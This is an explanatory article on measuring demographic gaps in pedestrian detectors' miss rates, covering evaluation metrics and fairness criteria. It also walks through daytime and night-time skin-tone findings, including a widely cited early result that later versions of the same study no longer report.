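# Pedestrian detection in low light across demographic groups: measuring and explaining gaps in error rates

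## Pedestrian detectors, demographic groups and error rates

A pedestrian detector is software that takes sensor data, usually a camera image, and outputs boxes around the people it finds, each with a confidence score. Self-driving vehicles rely on this software, as do ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when its sensors detect an imminent collision. All detectors miss some people, and since the late 2010s researchers have studied whether they miss some demographic groups more often than others, mostly by skin tone, age and sex. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) raised the question for skin tone in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, using street images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Night causes the most concern because cameras depend on light and about three in four pedestrian deaths in the United States happen after dark.

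### From an image to a list of boxes

Most current detectors are deep neural networks, programs trained on large numbers of images in which human annotators have marked the pedestrians. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) built a typical one in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*. The network's first part turns the pixels of a street image into features, which are numerical descriptions of the patterns in each region. The second part uses these features to estimate, for each position, whether the centre of a person lies there, how tall the person is in pixels, and what small correction the position needs. The output is a set of candidate boxes with confidence scores between 0 and 1. A higher score means stronger evidence of a person, but it is not necessarily a probability. The share of boxes scored 0.8 that contain a pedestrian may be well above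 or below 80%.

The detector has far too many candidate boxes at this stage, because several neighbouring positions respond to the same person. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box in each cluster and deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set amount. This works well for someone walking alone, but in a crowd it can delete the box of a second person who stands partly behind the first. Finally, the software discards every box whose score falls below the confidence threshold, which the developer or the tester chooses, and only the remaining boxes can influence what the car does.

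### Checking the boxes

To find out how good the remaining boxes are, testers compare them with ground-truth boxes, which human annotators have drawn around the real pedestrians. The two will almost never coincide to the pixel, so the comparison needs a measure of closeness. The standard one is overlap, or intersection over union (IoU):

overlap = area that the two boxes share ÷ area that they cover together

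Suppose an annotator has drawn a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, or 4,000 pixels in area. The detector outputs a box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share a region 30 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, or 3,000 pixels. Together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 pixels, so the overlap is 3,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.6.

Most tests of pedestrian detectors require an overlap of more than 0.5, so this box would pass. TU Delft, which hosts the EuroCity Persons benchmark of European street images, justifies this fairly lenient threshold on the grounds that pedestrians are not rigid, and the edges of the box shift as their arms and legs move. Some tests require 0.75, which this box would fail. If two boxes are the same size and differ only by a sideways shift, a threshold of 0.5 allows a shift of up to a third of the width, while 0.75 allows up to a seventh. Wilson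 and colleagues show example images with boxes that pass at 0.5 but fail at 0.75. For a car that needs to brake, drawing a loose box around a person is a very different failure from not detecting the person at all.

Once the overlap requirement is fixed, the evaluation program pairs the boxes off. It begins with the detector's highest-scoring box, pairs it with the ground-truth box that it overlaps most, provided the overlap is sufficient, and works down the list. Each ground-truth box can have only one partner. A detector's box with a partner is a true positive. A box without one is a false positive, or false alarm; it may sit on a signpost, or it may be a second box on a pedestrian who already has one. A ground-truth box that ends up with no partner is a miss, which the technical literature also calls a false negative. The miss rate follows directly:

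miss rate = misses ÷ (true positives + misses)

The denominator is the number of real pedestrians in the test. It excludes false alarms, which testers usually report separately as a number per image.

In a hypothetical night-time image of four pedestrians, the detector has four boxes left after the clean-up step. Three fit pedestrians: a woman under a street lamp (score 0.94), a man on the crossing (0.71) and someone in the shadow of a parked van (0.38). The fourth box, on an illuminated poster, scores 0.45. The last pedestrian, far down the road, has no box. A confidence threshold of 0.25 gives three true positives, one false alarm and one miss, so the miss rate is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 removes the false alarm, but it also discards the box the network had correctly placed on the person beside the van, and the miss rate rises to 50%.

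Real detectors show the same effect on a large scale. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from the EuroCity images and computed the miss rate at four thresholds. Two detectors behaved very differently: YOLOv12-S, a small, fast detector for objects of all kinds, and a version of Cascade R-CNN trained specifically on pedestrians.

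| Confidence threshold | Miss rate, YOLOv12-S | Miss rate, Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 31.3% | 8.1% |
| 0.75 | 62.0% | 10.8% |

A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold. Every working system has to trade misses against false alarms. A threshold of zero would accept every box, but a vehicle that brakes for posters and shadows is not safe either. Feifel and colleagues treat avoiding misses as the main objective for an automated vehicle, but they still regard false alarms scattered at random through the scene as a serious disruption to its operation.

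The miss rate also depends on which pedestrians the testers count. Many tests use the "reasonable" subset, which includes only people who are at least 50 pixels tall in the image and have little or nothing in front of them. This leaves out distant and half-hidden pedestrians, who are the hardest to detect. Feifel and colleagues show a street scene in which the rule also excludes a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car.

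### Comparing groups

In a group error-rate audit, the auditor sorts the pedestrians in the test images into groups and computes a finished detector's miss rate for each group. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited eight detectors that other teams had already trained. They used 8,311 street images from four collections, with 20,115 labels for age (child or adult), 16,070 for sex and 3,513 for skin tone. An audit uses the same detector and settings for every group, so a difference in miss rates cannot come from a difference in the detector. It can come from how the detector responds to the people themselves, from the scenes in which they appear, or from chance, and the audit alone cannot separate these causes.

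Error rates can also be compared across groups that are not demographic. Khoshkdahan and colleagues sorted pedestrians by posture and found that YOLOv12-S missed people with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride. The difference in miss rate was 11.4 percentage points at a threshold of 0.25 and 13.8 points at 0.5, so differences between groups, like miss rates themselves, depend on the threshold.

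Audits of pedestrian detectors concentrate on misses because every miss involves a real person, to whom an annotator can assign a group label, the demographic category that the person appears to belong to. A false alarm, such as a poster detected as a pedestrian, involves no real person to label. Other summaries of performance include average precision, which takes false alarms into account over all confidence thresholds. There are also several competing fairness criteria, and the one that requires equal miss rates for all groups is called equal opportunity.

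The quantity of interest is the miss-rate gap, which is the miss rate of the group thought to be disadvantaged minus that of the comparison group, in percentage points. If a detector misses 12% of children and 9% of adults, the gap is +3 points. A positive gap means that the detector misses the first group more often. Published papers use different sign conventions, so anyone comparing their results has to check how each gap was calculated. Li and colleagues subtract detection rates rather than miss rates, and would record the same result as −3. Khoshkdahan and colleagues subtract the larger group's miss rate from the smaller group's. In their sample, the detectors missed pedestrians with straight elbows more often than the rest, but about three quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows, so the gap is negative.

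Annotators in many studies label skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how readily it burns in the sun. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced it in 1975 with four types, all for white skin, and the types for brown and black skin came later. Wilson and colleagues merged types 1 to 3 into a lighter-skinned group and types 4 to 6 into a darker-skinned one. Critics consider the scale biased towards lighter skin and unsuitable for fairness tests. *TrustSkin* (2025), a paper on software for analysing facial expressions, repeats this objection. The newer Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed with Google, has ten tones and was designed to cover darker skin more evenly.

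### Why darkness matters

Traffic crashes killed 7,080 pedestrians in the United States in 2024, according to the official count in *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Of the deaths with a known light condition, 76% occurred in the dark, 20% in daylight, and 2% each at dusk and dawn. "Dark" means after nightfall, with or without street lamps.

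The proportion of pedestrian deaths that happen at night varies a good deal with age. Jackson, Raymond and Macek (2026) used the same federal records in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*, a report for the Governors Highway Safety Association. They found that about 87% of the pedestrians aged 16 to 44 who died in 2024 died at night. The figure was 72.6% for those aged 65 to 74, and about half for children up to 15 and for people aged 75 or older. On interstates, 82.9% of the deaths happened in the dark, compared with 55.0% on local roads.

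These shares of deaths do not measure how dangerous it is to walk at night. Measuring that would require knowing how far people walk by day and after dark, and, as Jackson and colleagues note, the United States has no good national data on miles walked. Far fewer people are out on foot at midnight than at midday, so the risk per mile is probably even more lopsided than the shares suggest, but we don't know by how much. Other conditions besides light also change after sunset. Drinking is more common at night, and NHTSA reports that the driver, the pedestrian or both had been drinking in 43% of fatal pedestrian crashes. The figures also don't measure how well detectors perform, since humans drove nearly all of the vehicles. They do show where a pedestrian detector could save the most lives, and therefore where its errors would do the most harm.

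Whether darkness raises everyone's miss rate is a separate question from whether it raises the miss rate of some groups more than that of others. Suppose a detector misses 10% of both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians by day, and 25% of both at night. Darkness has made the detector much worse, but the gap between the groups is zero at both times. If the detector instead misses 25% of lighter-skinned and 31% of darker-skinned pedestrians at night, darkness has opened a gap of +6 points. If the gap is +4 points both by day and at night, one group is always worse off and darkness does not explain the gap. Distinguishing the last two cases requires four miss rates, one for each group in each condition, because night-time data alone would show a gap in both.

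A claim that low light raises the miss rate more for one group than for another can refer to percentage points or to ratios. Suppose one group's miss rate rises from 5% by day to 10% at night, and the other's rises from 10% to 20%. The gap grows from 5 to 10 percentage points, but the second group's miss rate is twice the first's both by day and at night. Percentage points are more useful for safety because they show how many more people are missed. With a gap of 10 points, the car misses ten more of every hundred pedestrians it encounters from the second group than it would at the first group's rate.

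## Which error is compared between groups

Most fairness criteria were developed for software that makes a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two of the best-known criteria and compared them with an older one. In the paper's notation, Y is the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay), Ŷ is the prediction (1 if the software predicts repayment, so the bank lends) and A is the applicant's group (0 or 1). Pr means probability, and the vertical bar means "given that".

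The older criterion is statistical parity, also called demographic parity:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Demographic parity requires a bank to lend to the same share of each group. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could meet this requirement by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The requirement also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' true repayment rates differ.

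Their first alternative is equalized odds:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0

Equalized odds requires that, among people who would repay a loan (y = 1), the same share of each group gets one, so true-positive rates are equal. It also requires equal false-positive rates, meaning that the same share of each group gets a loan among people who would default (y = 0). Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only the first condition. A perfect predictor satisfies both conditions.

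### What carries over to detection

The condition for y = 0 has no counterpart in pedestrian detection. A false-positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of negative cases (false positives plus true negatives). A true negative would be a place without a pedestrian where the detector correctly puts no box, and an empty road has unlimited possible boxes. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) treats true negatives as undefined in detection. False positives also can't be counted separately for each group, because they have no group label.

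Equalized odds therefore cannot be used, and neither can the average odds difference, a common summary that averages the gaps in the true-positive and false-positive rates. Li and colleagues also leave out the average odds difference because they labelled only pedestrians in the "reasonable" subset, so a box that matches none of the labelled people may still contain a real pedestrian who was too small or too hidden for that subset.

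Equal opportunity can still be used, because it concerns only real pedestrians. It requires equal miss rates, since the true-positive rate is one minus the miss rate. Statistical parity can also be used, but Li and colleagues point out that it now gives the same number. Everyone with a group label in an audit is a real pedestrian, so Y = 1 for all of them and the condition "given that Y = 1" excludes nobody. This also means that a perfect detector finds 100% of both groups, so the objection about perfect predictors no longer applies. If a paper reports a small statistical parity difference and a small equal opportunity difference, the two results count as one piece of evidence.

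The same detection rates can look different depending on how researchers summarise them. *RESFL* (2025), a paper on training models without pooling users' data, reports the largest difference in recall (the true-positive rate) between any two groups, and the ratio of the worst group's recall to the best group's. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), on face detection, uses the standard deviation of recall across groups. With two groups, the standard deviation is half the gap, so a gap of 6 points becomes a disparity of 3. It also has no sign, so it doesn't show which group the detector misses more.

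When a detector finds most people, the ratio of two groups' detection rates can hide a large difference in their miss rates. Under the four-fifths rule in US anti-discrimination practice, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most favoured group's. A detector that finds 98% of one group and 80% of another would pass, with a ratio of 0.82, even though its miss rate is ten times as high for the second group (20%) as for the first (2%).

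Hardt and colleagues also proposed repairing an unfair classifier after training by giving each group its own threshold. This is hard to apply to pedestrian detection because the software would need a group label for each candidate box, including boxes on posters, before it had classified the box as containing a person or not.

### Average precision and the size of the group

Many detection papers report average precision (AP) instead of miss rates. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct:

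precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Precision depends on the confidence threshold, and AP summarises it over all thresholds. The evaluation program goes through the detector's boxes from the highest score to the lowest and records the precision at each correct box. It then averages these values over all real pedestrians, counting zero for anyone without a correct box. In the hypothetical night-time image described earlier, the first two boxes are correct (precision 1 and 1), the third contains the poster, and the fourth is correct (precision 3/4). The distant pedestrian contributes 0. The AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 69%. Benchmarks differ in details such as how they smooth the precision-recall curve.

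This works reasonably well for comparing two detectors on the same images. It misleads when the comparison is between groups of different sizes. Suppose the test images contain 400 people from one group and 100 from another, and the detector finds 90% of each. It also produces 50 false alarms. Since these belong to neither group, the evaluation program charges all 50 to both:

- larger group: 360 ÷ (360 + 50) = 88%
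- smaller group: 90 ÷ (90 + 50) = 64%

The detector treats the two groups identically, but its precision differs between them by 24 points. AP has the same problem because it averages precision values.

Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, described this effect for categories of object. They write precision at a confidence level c as

P(c) = R(c) · N ÷ (R(c) · N + F(c))

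where R(c) is recall, N the number of real objects in the category and F(c) the number of false alarms. With the same recall and the same false alarms, a larger N gives a higher precision. Their remedy is to put the same constant in place of N for every category. The correction can reverse a ranking. Their test set had 4,528 people and 244 cows, and one leading detector of the time had an AP of 0.410 for people and 0.214 for cows. After normalization the figures were 0.214 for people and 0.311 for cows. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, who ran the benchmark behind these images, adopted a similar correction and concluded that people were harder to detect than the raw figures had suggested.

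In the example of 400 and 100 people, setting N to 250 for both groups gives each a precision of 225 ÷ 275, or 82%. But if both groups also have the same false alarms, their precision can differ only when their recall does, so one might as well compare the miss rates directly.

Image classifiers, which decide whether an object appears anywhere in a picture, have a closely related problem. *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (Hall, Chern and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on pictures of men and pictures of women. Judged by raw AP, CLIP seemed better at recognising umbrellas and dresses in pictures of women. When the researchers gave both groups one positive picture for every five negative ones, these differences shrank or disappeared, and for earrings and helmets the advantage switched to the other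 group. But the correction did not make CLIP look fairer overall, because the average over all objects, which had shown no significant gap, now showed one in favour of pictures of men.

*meval* (2025), which presents a toolbox for analysing model performance in subgroups, states that, as a general rule, AP is not meaningfully comparable between samples with different proportions of positive cases. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that, when positive cases are much rarer in one subgroup, choosing models by the area under the precision-recall curve favours the other subgroup. Detection has no true negatives, so a detector has no proportion of positive cases, but the number of pedestrians per false alarm affects its precision in the same way.

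Wilson and colleagues used AP, and their validation images contained 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned pedestrians, close to the proportions in the example. Group size probably had little effect on their figures at an overlap of 0.5, because both groups had an AP above 90%, which leaves little room for high-scoring false alarms. At 0.75, more boxes count as false alarms, and the effect could be larger if the evaluation counted a loose box around a member of one group as a false alarm for the other group as well.

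### Finding the person and fitting the box

AP50 and AP75, which require an overlap of 0.5 and 0.75, can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a gap exists. In Wilson and colleagues' results, averaged over eight detectors, AP50 was 92.0% for lighter-skinned and 91.4% for darker-skinned pedestrians. AP75 was 67.1% and 55.9%, a difference of 11.2 points.

When the required overlap rises from 0.5 to 0.75, a loose box counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian inside it counts as a miss, even though the detector's output is unchanged and a car using it would still have a box on that person. A gap at AP75 with almost none at AP50 therefore means that the boxes fit one group less well, not that the detector failed to find people in that group. A poor fit may still matter, for example if the car uses the box to judge how far away someone is.

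The fit also depends on how annotators drew the boxes. The eight detectors were trained on MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, whose "person" boxes generally leave out umbrellas and suitcases. The boxes in the street images used for testing often include them. A detector that correctly outlines a woman but not her suitcase can fail at 0.75 for that reason alone, and if one group in the sample carried more luggage, a gap would follow. Wilson and colleagues also trained a version of one architecture on the street images, and its AP75 gap was 6.3 points, compared with 9.5 for the version trained on MS COCO. The smaller gap is consistent with drawing conventions explaining part of the difference, although with 100 darker-skinned pedestrians the change could easily be chance.

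Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) criticise AP in *Localization Recall Precision* because it doesn't directly measure how well boxes fit. Their alternative has separate components for fit, misses and false alarms. These components are more useful than any total for comparing groups.

### The formula for "predictive inequity"

Wilson and colleagues also proposed a fairness measure of their own. It uses a loss, a number that is larger the worse the model does on a given person. One draws a lighter-skinned person x and a darker-skinned person x′ at random, subtracts the second loss from the first, replaces any negative result with zero, and averages over all such pairs:

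predictive inequity = E[ max( loss(x) − loss(x′), 0 ) ]

The simplest loss for a detector is 1 for a missed person and 0 for a detected one. If the detector misses 10% of both groups, the difference is positive only when the detector misses the lighter-skinned person and finds the darker-skinned one, which happens in 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of the pairs. The measure is therefore 0.09 even though there is no gap between the groups. Taking the maximum pair by pair discards the cases in which the detector misses only the darker-skinned person, which would have cancelled the others out.

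If the detector misses a share p of the lighter-skinned group and q of the darker-skinned group, the formula gives p(1 − q). When q rises from 10% to 20% while p stays at 10%, the result falls from 0.09 to 0.08, so the measure improves as the detector gets worse for darker-skinned people. And if low light raises both miss rates from 10% to 30%, the result rises from 0.09 to 0.21, which looks like a growing inequity at night although the two groups still have equal miss rates.

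Swapping the groups fixes the direction, but q(1 − p) is still 0.09 when both rates are 10%, even though there is no gap. Subtracting the original formula from the swapped one works, because q(1 − p) − p(1 − q) = q − p, which is the ordinary miss-rate gap. The flaw does not affect the paper's tables, because they contain AP figures rather than values of this formula.

### Confidence scores and thresholds

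A miss rate ignores how close a detection came to failing. A box with a score of 0.51 and a box with a score of 0.99 both count as successes at a threshold of 0.5, though a little more fog might remove the first. Pathiraja and colleagues therefore add two measures based on scores. Average true positive confidence is the mean score of the correct boxes, and average false positive confidence is the mean score of the false alarms. They would call a detector fair only if both of these, as well as recall and precision, were equal across groups. (What they abbreviate as AP is precision as defined above, without the averaging over thresholds.)

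The first of the new measures can be misleading because its average leaves out people the detector misses. In one group of ten, for example, the detector might find everyone, eight with a score of 0.9 and two with a score of 0.3, for an average of 0.78. In another group of ten, it might find eight people with a score of 0.9 and miss two. The second group's average is higher, at 0.90, even though the detector serves that group worse. The measure is therefore informative only alongside the miss rate.

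The second measure again requires deciding which group a false alarm belongs to. Pathiraja and colleagues tested a detector on *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 32,000 photographs of people in various occupations and pastimes, with labels for skin tone. To assign false alarms to groups, they kept only photographs in which all the labelled people had the same skin tone. This allowed them to count false alarms by group, but a false alarm on a signpost behind a dark-skinned man is still an error about the signpost. The detector had done better on lighter skin on the full set, but on the selected photographs it did better on darker skin by every measure except true positive confidence. Recall was among the measures that reversed, and it doesn't count false alarms, so the choice of photographs must have contributed to the reversal.

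The distribution of scores in each group determines how the gap changes with the threshold. Hardt and colleagues show that if the score is statistically independent of group given the true outcome, the groups have equal error rates at every threshold. Equal error rates at one threshold don't imply equal rates at others. Suppose a detector finds nine of ten people in group A with a score of 0.9 and gives the tenth no box. Of ten people in group B, it finds eight with a score of 0.9 and two with a score of 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, it misses 10% of A and none of B. At 0.75, it misses 10% of A and 20% of B, so the gap (B minus A) goes from −10 to +10 percentage points.

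The measurements by Khoshkdahan and colleagues show milder versions of this, for posture rather than demographic groups. F2DNet, a detector built for pedestrians, missed people with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride, by 2.9 points at a threshold of 0.25 and 10.8 points at 0.75. For YOLOv12-S, the same gap shrank from 13.8 points at 0.5 to 12.6 at 0.75, where it missed most people in both groups. The gap must eventually shrink, because a threshold that discards every box gives both groups a miss rate of 100%. YOLOv12-X, a larger version, missed people seen from the side 0.3 points less often than people facing the camera at a threshold of zero, but 3.4 points more often at 0.75.

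Khoshkdahan and colleagues also report Cohen's h, which compares two miss rates p and q on a transformed scale:

h = 2 arcsin √p − 2 arcsin √q

The transformation gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. Miss rates of 10% and 5% give an h of 0.19, while 50% and 45% give 0.10. As the threshold rose from 0 to 0.75, the leg-posture gap of YOLOv12-X more than tripled, from 4.6 to 15.7 points, while h rose from 0.20 to 0.32, or to about one and a half times its initial value. How much the bias grew therefore depends on the scale.

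We should therefore expect published gaps by skin tone, age and sex to change size often, and sometimes sign, when someone scores the same detector on the same people with a different metric. An appendix table in Wilson and colleagues' paper has an example. For 1,855 lighter-skinned and 570 darker-skinned pedestrians with nothing in front of them, the average AP50 was half a point higher for the darker-skinned group, but the average AP75 was 3.5 points higher for the lighter-skinned group. A gap in miss rates at an overlap of 0.5 would be much harder to attribute to the choice of metric if it kept its sign across all the thresholds a car might plausibly use.

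## What studies of skin tone in daylight and darkness found

The best-known figures on skin tone and pedestrian detection come from a single Berkeley driving dataset, BDD100K, which contains 100,000 street images taken by day, at dusk or at night. It came with boxes around the pedestrians but no skin-tone labels, so Wilson and colleagues added them.

The researchers started with pedestrians of every size, but even a single annotator labelled the same small image differently on different occasions. They therefore kept only people whose box covered at least 10,000 pixels, such as a box 60 pixels wide and 170 tall. This left 487 people in the validation images, which the researchers used for testing and labelled themselves. The training images had 4,979 boxes that were large enough. Three crowd workers looked at each, and a label counted if at least two of them chose it. This produced 2,724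 people labelled "lighter-skinned" and 789 labelled "darker-skinned".

Li and colleagues labelled age and sex in BDD100K themselves but used the same existing skin-tone labels, and their counts are again 2,724 and 789. Any mistakes the crowd workers made therefore carry over into this study's results. The two studies look mostly at different people, though, since the main results of Wilson and colleagues concern the 487 in the validation images.

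### Day and night together

The main test by Wilson and colleagues used eight ready-made detectors, four versions of Faster R-CNN and four of its successor, Mask R-CNN. As described earlier, the detectors showed almost no gap on average at an overlap of 0.5, but their average AP75 was 11.2 points lower for darker-skinned people. Every detector had a lower AP75 for darker-skinned people, by between 6.3 and 16.4 points, but at an overlap of 0.5 two of the eight did better on darker-skinned people.

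Agreement among all eight detectors is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because the detectors learned from the same photographs, share much of their design, and were tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people. If the ground-truth boxes around those people happened to be unusually wide, every detector would appear to fit them badly.

Detectors have more trouble placing a box around someone who is partly hidden, so a group that appears more often in crowds would get looser boxes. To check whether this explained the gap, Wilson and colleagues repeated the test without occluded people. AP75 rose to 74.6% for lighter-skinned and 62.1% for darker-skinned pedestrians, but the gap grew slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5 points, so occlusion does not explain the looser boxes. At the more lenient overlap, AP50 was nearly the same for both groups, at 94.9% and 94.8%, with four detectors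 favouring each group.

Miss rates measure more directly who goes undetected. In the current version of their paper, Li and colleagues report that eight detectors missed an average of 30.15% of lighter-skinned and 29.71% of darker-skinned people at an overlap of 0.5. The detectors therefore missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often, a miss-rate gap of −0.44 points (+0.44 in the paper's sign convention).

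This near-zero average combines two opposite patterns. The four general detectors, which find objects of all kinds (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN), all missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them. Three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet) missed darker-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, though none of the differences was significant. The average gap was −2.5 points for the general detectors and +1.6 for the specialised ones.

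The general detectors also missed far fewer pedestrians, between 3% and 8% of each group, compared with 43% to 65% for the specialised ones. The paper's definition of the miss rate specifies the required overlap but not the confidence threshold, so part of this difference may come from the threshold. Nobody would put a detector in a car if it missed half of the large, nearby pedestrians, so the results for the general detectors are more relevant to real vehicles. These results also agree with the slight AP50 advantage for darker-skinned people that Wilson and colleagues found among unobstructed people in the training images.

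### The 7.5-point gap of 2023

Many people have heard of a different result, from the first version of Li and colleagues' paper, which they posted in August 2023 as *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. That version reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people more often than lighter-skinned people, by an average of 7.52 percentage points. The gap was 7.14 points by day and 9.68 at night, which suggested that darkness widened it.

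Two of the eight detectors produced practically all of this. In the first version, the gap was about 31 points for YOLOX and 28 for RetinaNet, while the other six averaged about 0.2. The overall average follows:

(31 + 28 + 6 × 0.2) ÷ 8 ≈ 7.5

YOLOX and RetinaNet also had exactly the same miss rate for darker-skinned people, 38.78%, or 306 of 789 people. They are different networks, and their miss rates for lighter-skinned people differed by about three percentage points. The match could be a coincidence, but a fault in how the evaluation handled their output seems more likely.

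The current version supports the same conclusion. In it, Li and colleagues report miss rates for darker-skinned people of 3.80% for YOLOX and 4.44% for RetinaNet, or 30 and 35 people missed instead of 306. The average gap of the other six detectors has barely changed, at about 0.3 points. At night, these six missed lighter-skinned people about 2 points more often in both versions. The night-time gap of +9.68 points in the first version therefore came entirely from YOLOX and RetinaNet, whose gaps at night must have averaged roughly 45 points.

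The current version presents the new figures without mentioning the old ones or explaining the change. A processing error is inferred from the numbers, and the authors have not confirmed it there, but they no longer report the gap. By April 2024 the paper had its present title, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, which does not mention skin. In June 2025 Li and colleagues presented the journal article at FSE, a software engineering conference. Its abstract reports gaps by age and, at night, by sex, but none by skin tone.

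The first result is still in circulation. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* described the disparities as "alarming", but noted that the study had not yet been peer reviewed. A news page of King's College London, where one of the authors works, also still carries the original finding. In the research literature, Pathiraja and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often, especially at night. It is therefore useful to check which version of the study a claim comes from.

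### After dark

In a separate test of whether darkness caused the looser boxes, Wilson and colleagues trained a single design, Faster R-CNN, on BDD100K ten times. They split the validation images by time of day and averaged the results across the ten runs.

| | People (lighter / darker) | AP50 (lighter / darker) | AP75 (lighter / darker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 297 / 75 | 91.8% / 91.0% | 63.9% / 58.4% |
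| Night | 69 / 15 | 81.4% / 91.7% | 41.7% / 53.2% |

In daylight, the detector did better on lighter-skinned people, the familiar pattern, by a small margin at AP50 and a larger one at AP75. At night, it did better on darker-skinned people, by 10.3 points at AP50 and 11.5 at AP75.

AP50 fell by about ten points after dark for the lighter-skinned group, as expected, but rose slightly for the darker-skinned group. This rise should not be read as a night-time advantage for darker skin, because there is no reason why darkness should make anyone easier to detect. The darker-skinned group had 15 people, so each accounts for almost 7% of the result, and they may have stood closer to the car or under better street lamps. Repeating the training ten times does not solve this problem, because all ten detectors were tested on the same 15 people.

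Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that time of day explained the overall gap. This conclusion is reasonable because the AP75 gap was already present in the daytime, when most of the people in the sample appeared. But the test was far too small to show whether darkness itself affects the gap.

The training images contain more people at night. Li and colleagues report percentages that correspond to 411 lighter-skinned and 119 darker-skinned people after dark. The next table shows their current results as gaps in miss rate, with a plus sign where the detector missed darker-skinned people more often. The first four detectors are the general ones.

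| Detector | Gap by day (points) | Lighter-skinned people missed at night (of 411) | Darker-skinned people missed at night (of 119) | Gap at night (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | −0.9 | 29 | 3 | −4.5 |
| RetinaNet | −3.1 | 55 | 6 | −8.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | −2.2 | 37 | 5 | −4.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | −1.9 | 30 | 4 | −3.9 |
| ALFNet | +1.6 | 302 | 88 | +0.5 |
| CSP | +3.9 | 379 | 110 | +0.2 |
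| MGAN | +2.6 | 352 | 100 | −1.6 |
| PRNet | +0.2 | 367 | 103 | −2.7 |

Averaged over all eight detectors, the miss rate by day was about 27% for both groups. (The paper reports a daytime gap of 0.15 points to the disadvantage of lighter-skinned people, but its rows average out to 0.04 points to the disadvantage of darker-skinned people.) At night, the average rose to about 47% for lighter-skinned people and 44% for darker-skinned people, a gap of 3.2 points. If the sample is representative, darkness makes detectors worse for everyone and slightly more so for lighter-skinned people, which is the opposite of what the first version reported. Li and colleagues did not find the average difference statistically significant at either time of day.

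The specialised detectors' night results are weak evidence about a gap between the groups. CSP missed 92% of both groups, and a detector that misses almost everyone leaves little room for a difference. The general detectors worked much better, and all four had a lower miss rate for darker-skinned people, but the difference rests on very few people. YOLOX missed 3 of the 119 darker-skinned people and would have missed about 8 at its miss rate for lighter-skinned people, so its gap of −4.5 percentage points amounts to about five people. The four detectors were also tested on the same pedestrians in the same images, so their results are not independent confirmations.

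Darkness might harm one group more than another by lowering contrast. Against a dark background, a person with dark skin stands out less than a person with light skin, at least where the skin is visible. Li and colleagues sorted their images into three classes by contrast, measured by how widely grey values vary across the whole image. The detectors missed about 27% of each group in the images with the highest contrast and about 44% to 45% in those with the lowest. In all three classes, the groups' miss rates differed by no more than one percentage point.

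This counts somewhat against the contrast explanation, but the measure is crude. A night-time street with bright headlamps and a black sky has high overall contrast, even if a pedestrian in front of a dark hedge is barely visible. Measuring the contrast between each person and the background immediately behind them would be a better test. The lowest class also included only 46 darker-skinned people.

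### Darkened photographs and simulated streets

Street images taken at night show different people from those taken by day, standing in different places. Pathiraja and colleagues wanted to vary the light while keeping the people constant. They used DETR, a detector based on the transformer, a type of neural network that can relate every part of an image to every other part. They thought it might therefore respond to the whole figure instead of a few pixels of exposed skin.

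Pathiraja and colleagues first used the FACET photographs, whose annotators recorded skin tone on the Monk scale. Because light changes how skin looks, annotators could mark a range of tones for one person. FACET also has labels for lighting, and the researchers compared "well-lit" people with "dimly lit" ones. They left out the labels "overexposed" and "underexposed" because these describe the camera's settings more than the light in the scene.

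When the researchers darkened the photographs artificially, DETR did better on people with lighter skin, but in photographs that were already dim, it did about equally well on both groups. As described earlier, the order reversed when they kept only photographs in which all the labelled people had the same skin tone.

One reason for the discrepancy may be that artificial darkening, which multiplies every pixel value by the same factor, is a poor imitation of night. If a coat has a pixel value of 60 and the wall behind it 80, cutting the brightness to a quarter gives 15 and 20, and the coat is still three quarters as bright as the wall. Random noise shrinks by the same factor, so multiplying every value by four would nearly restore the original image.

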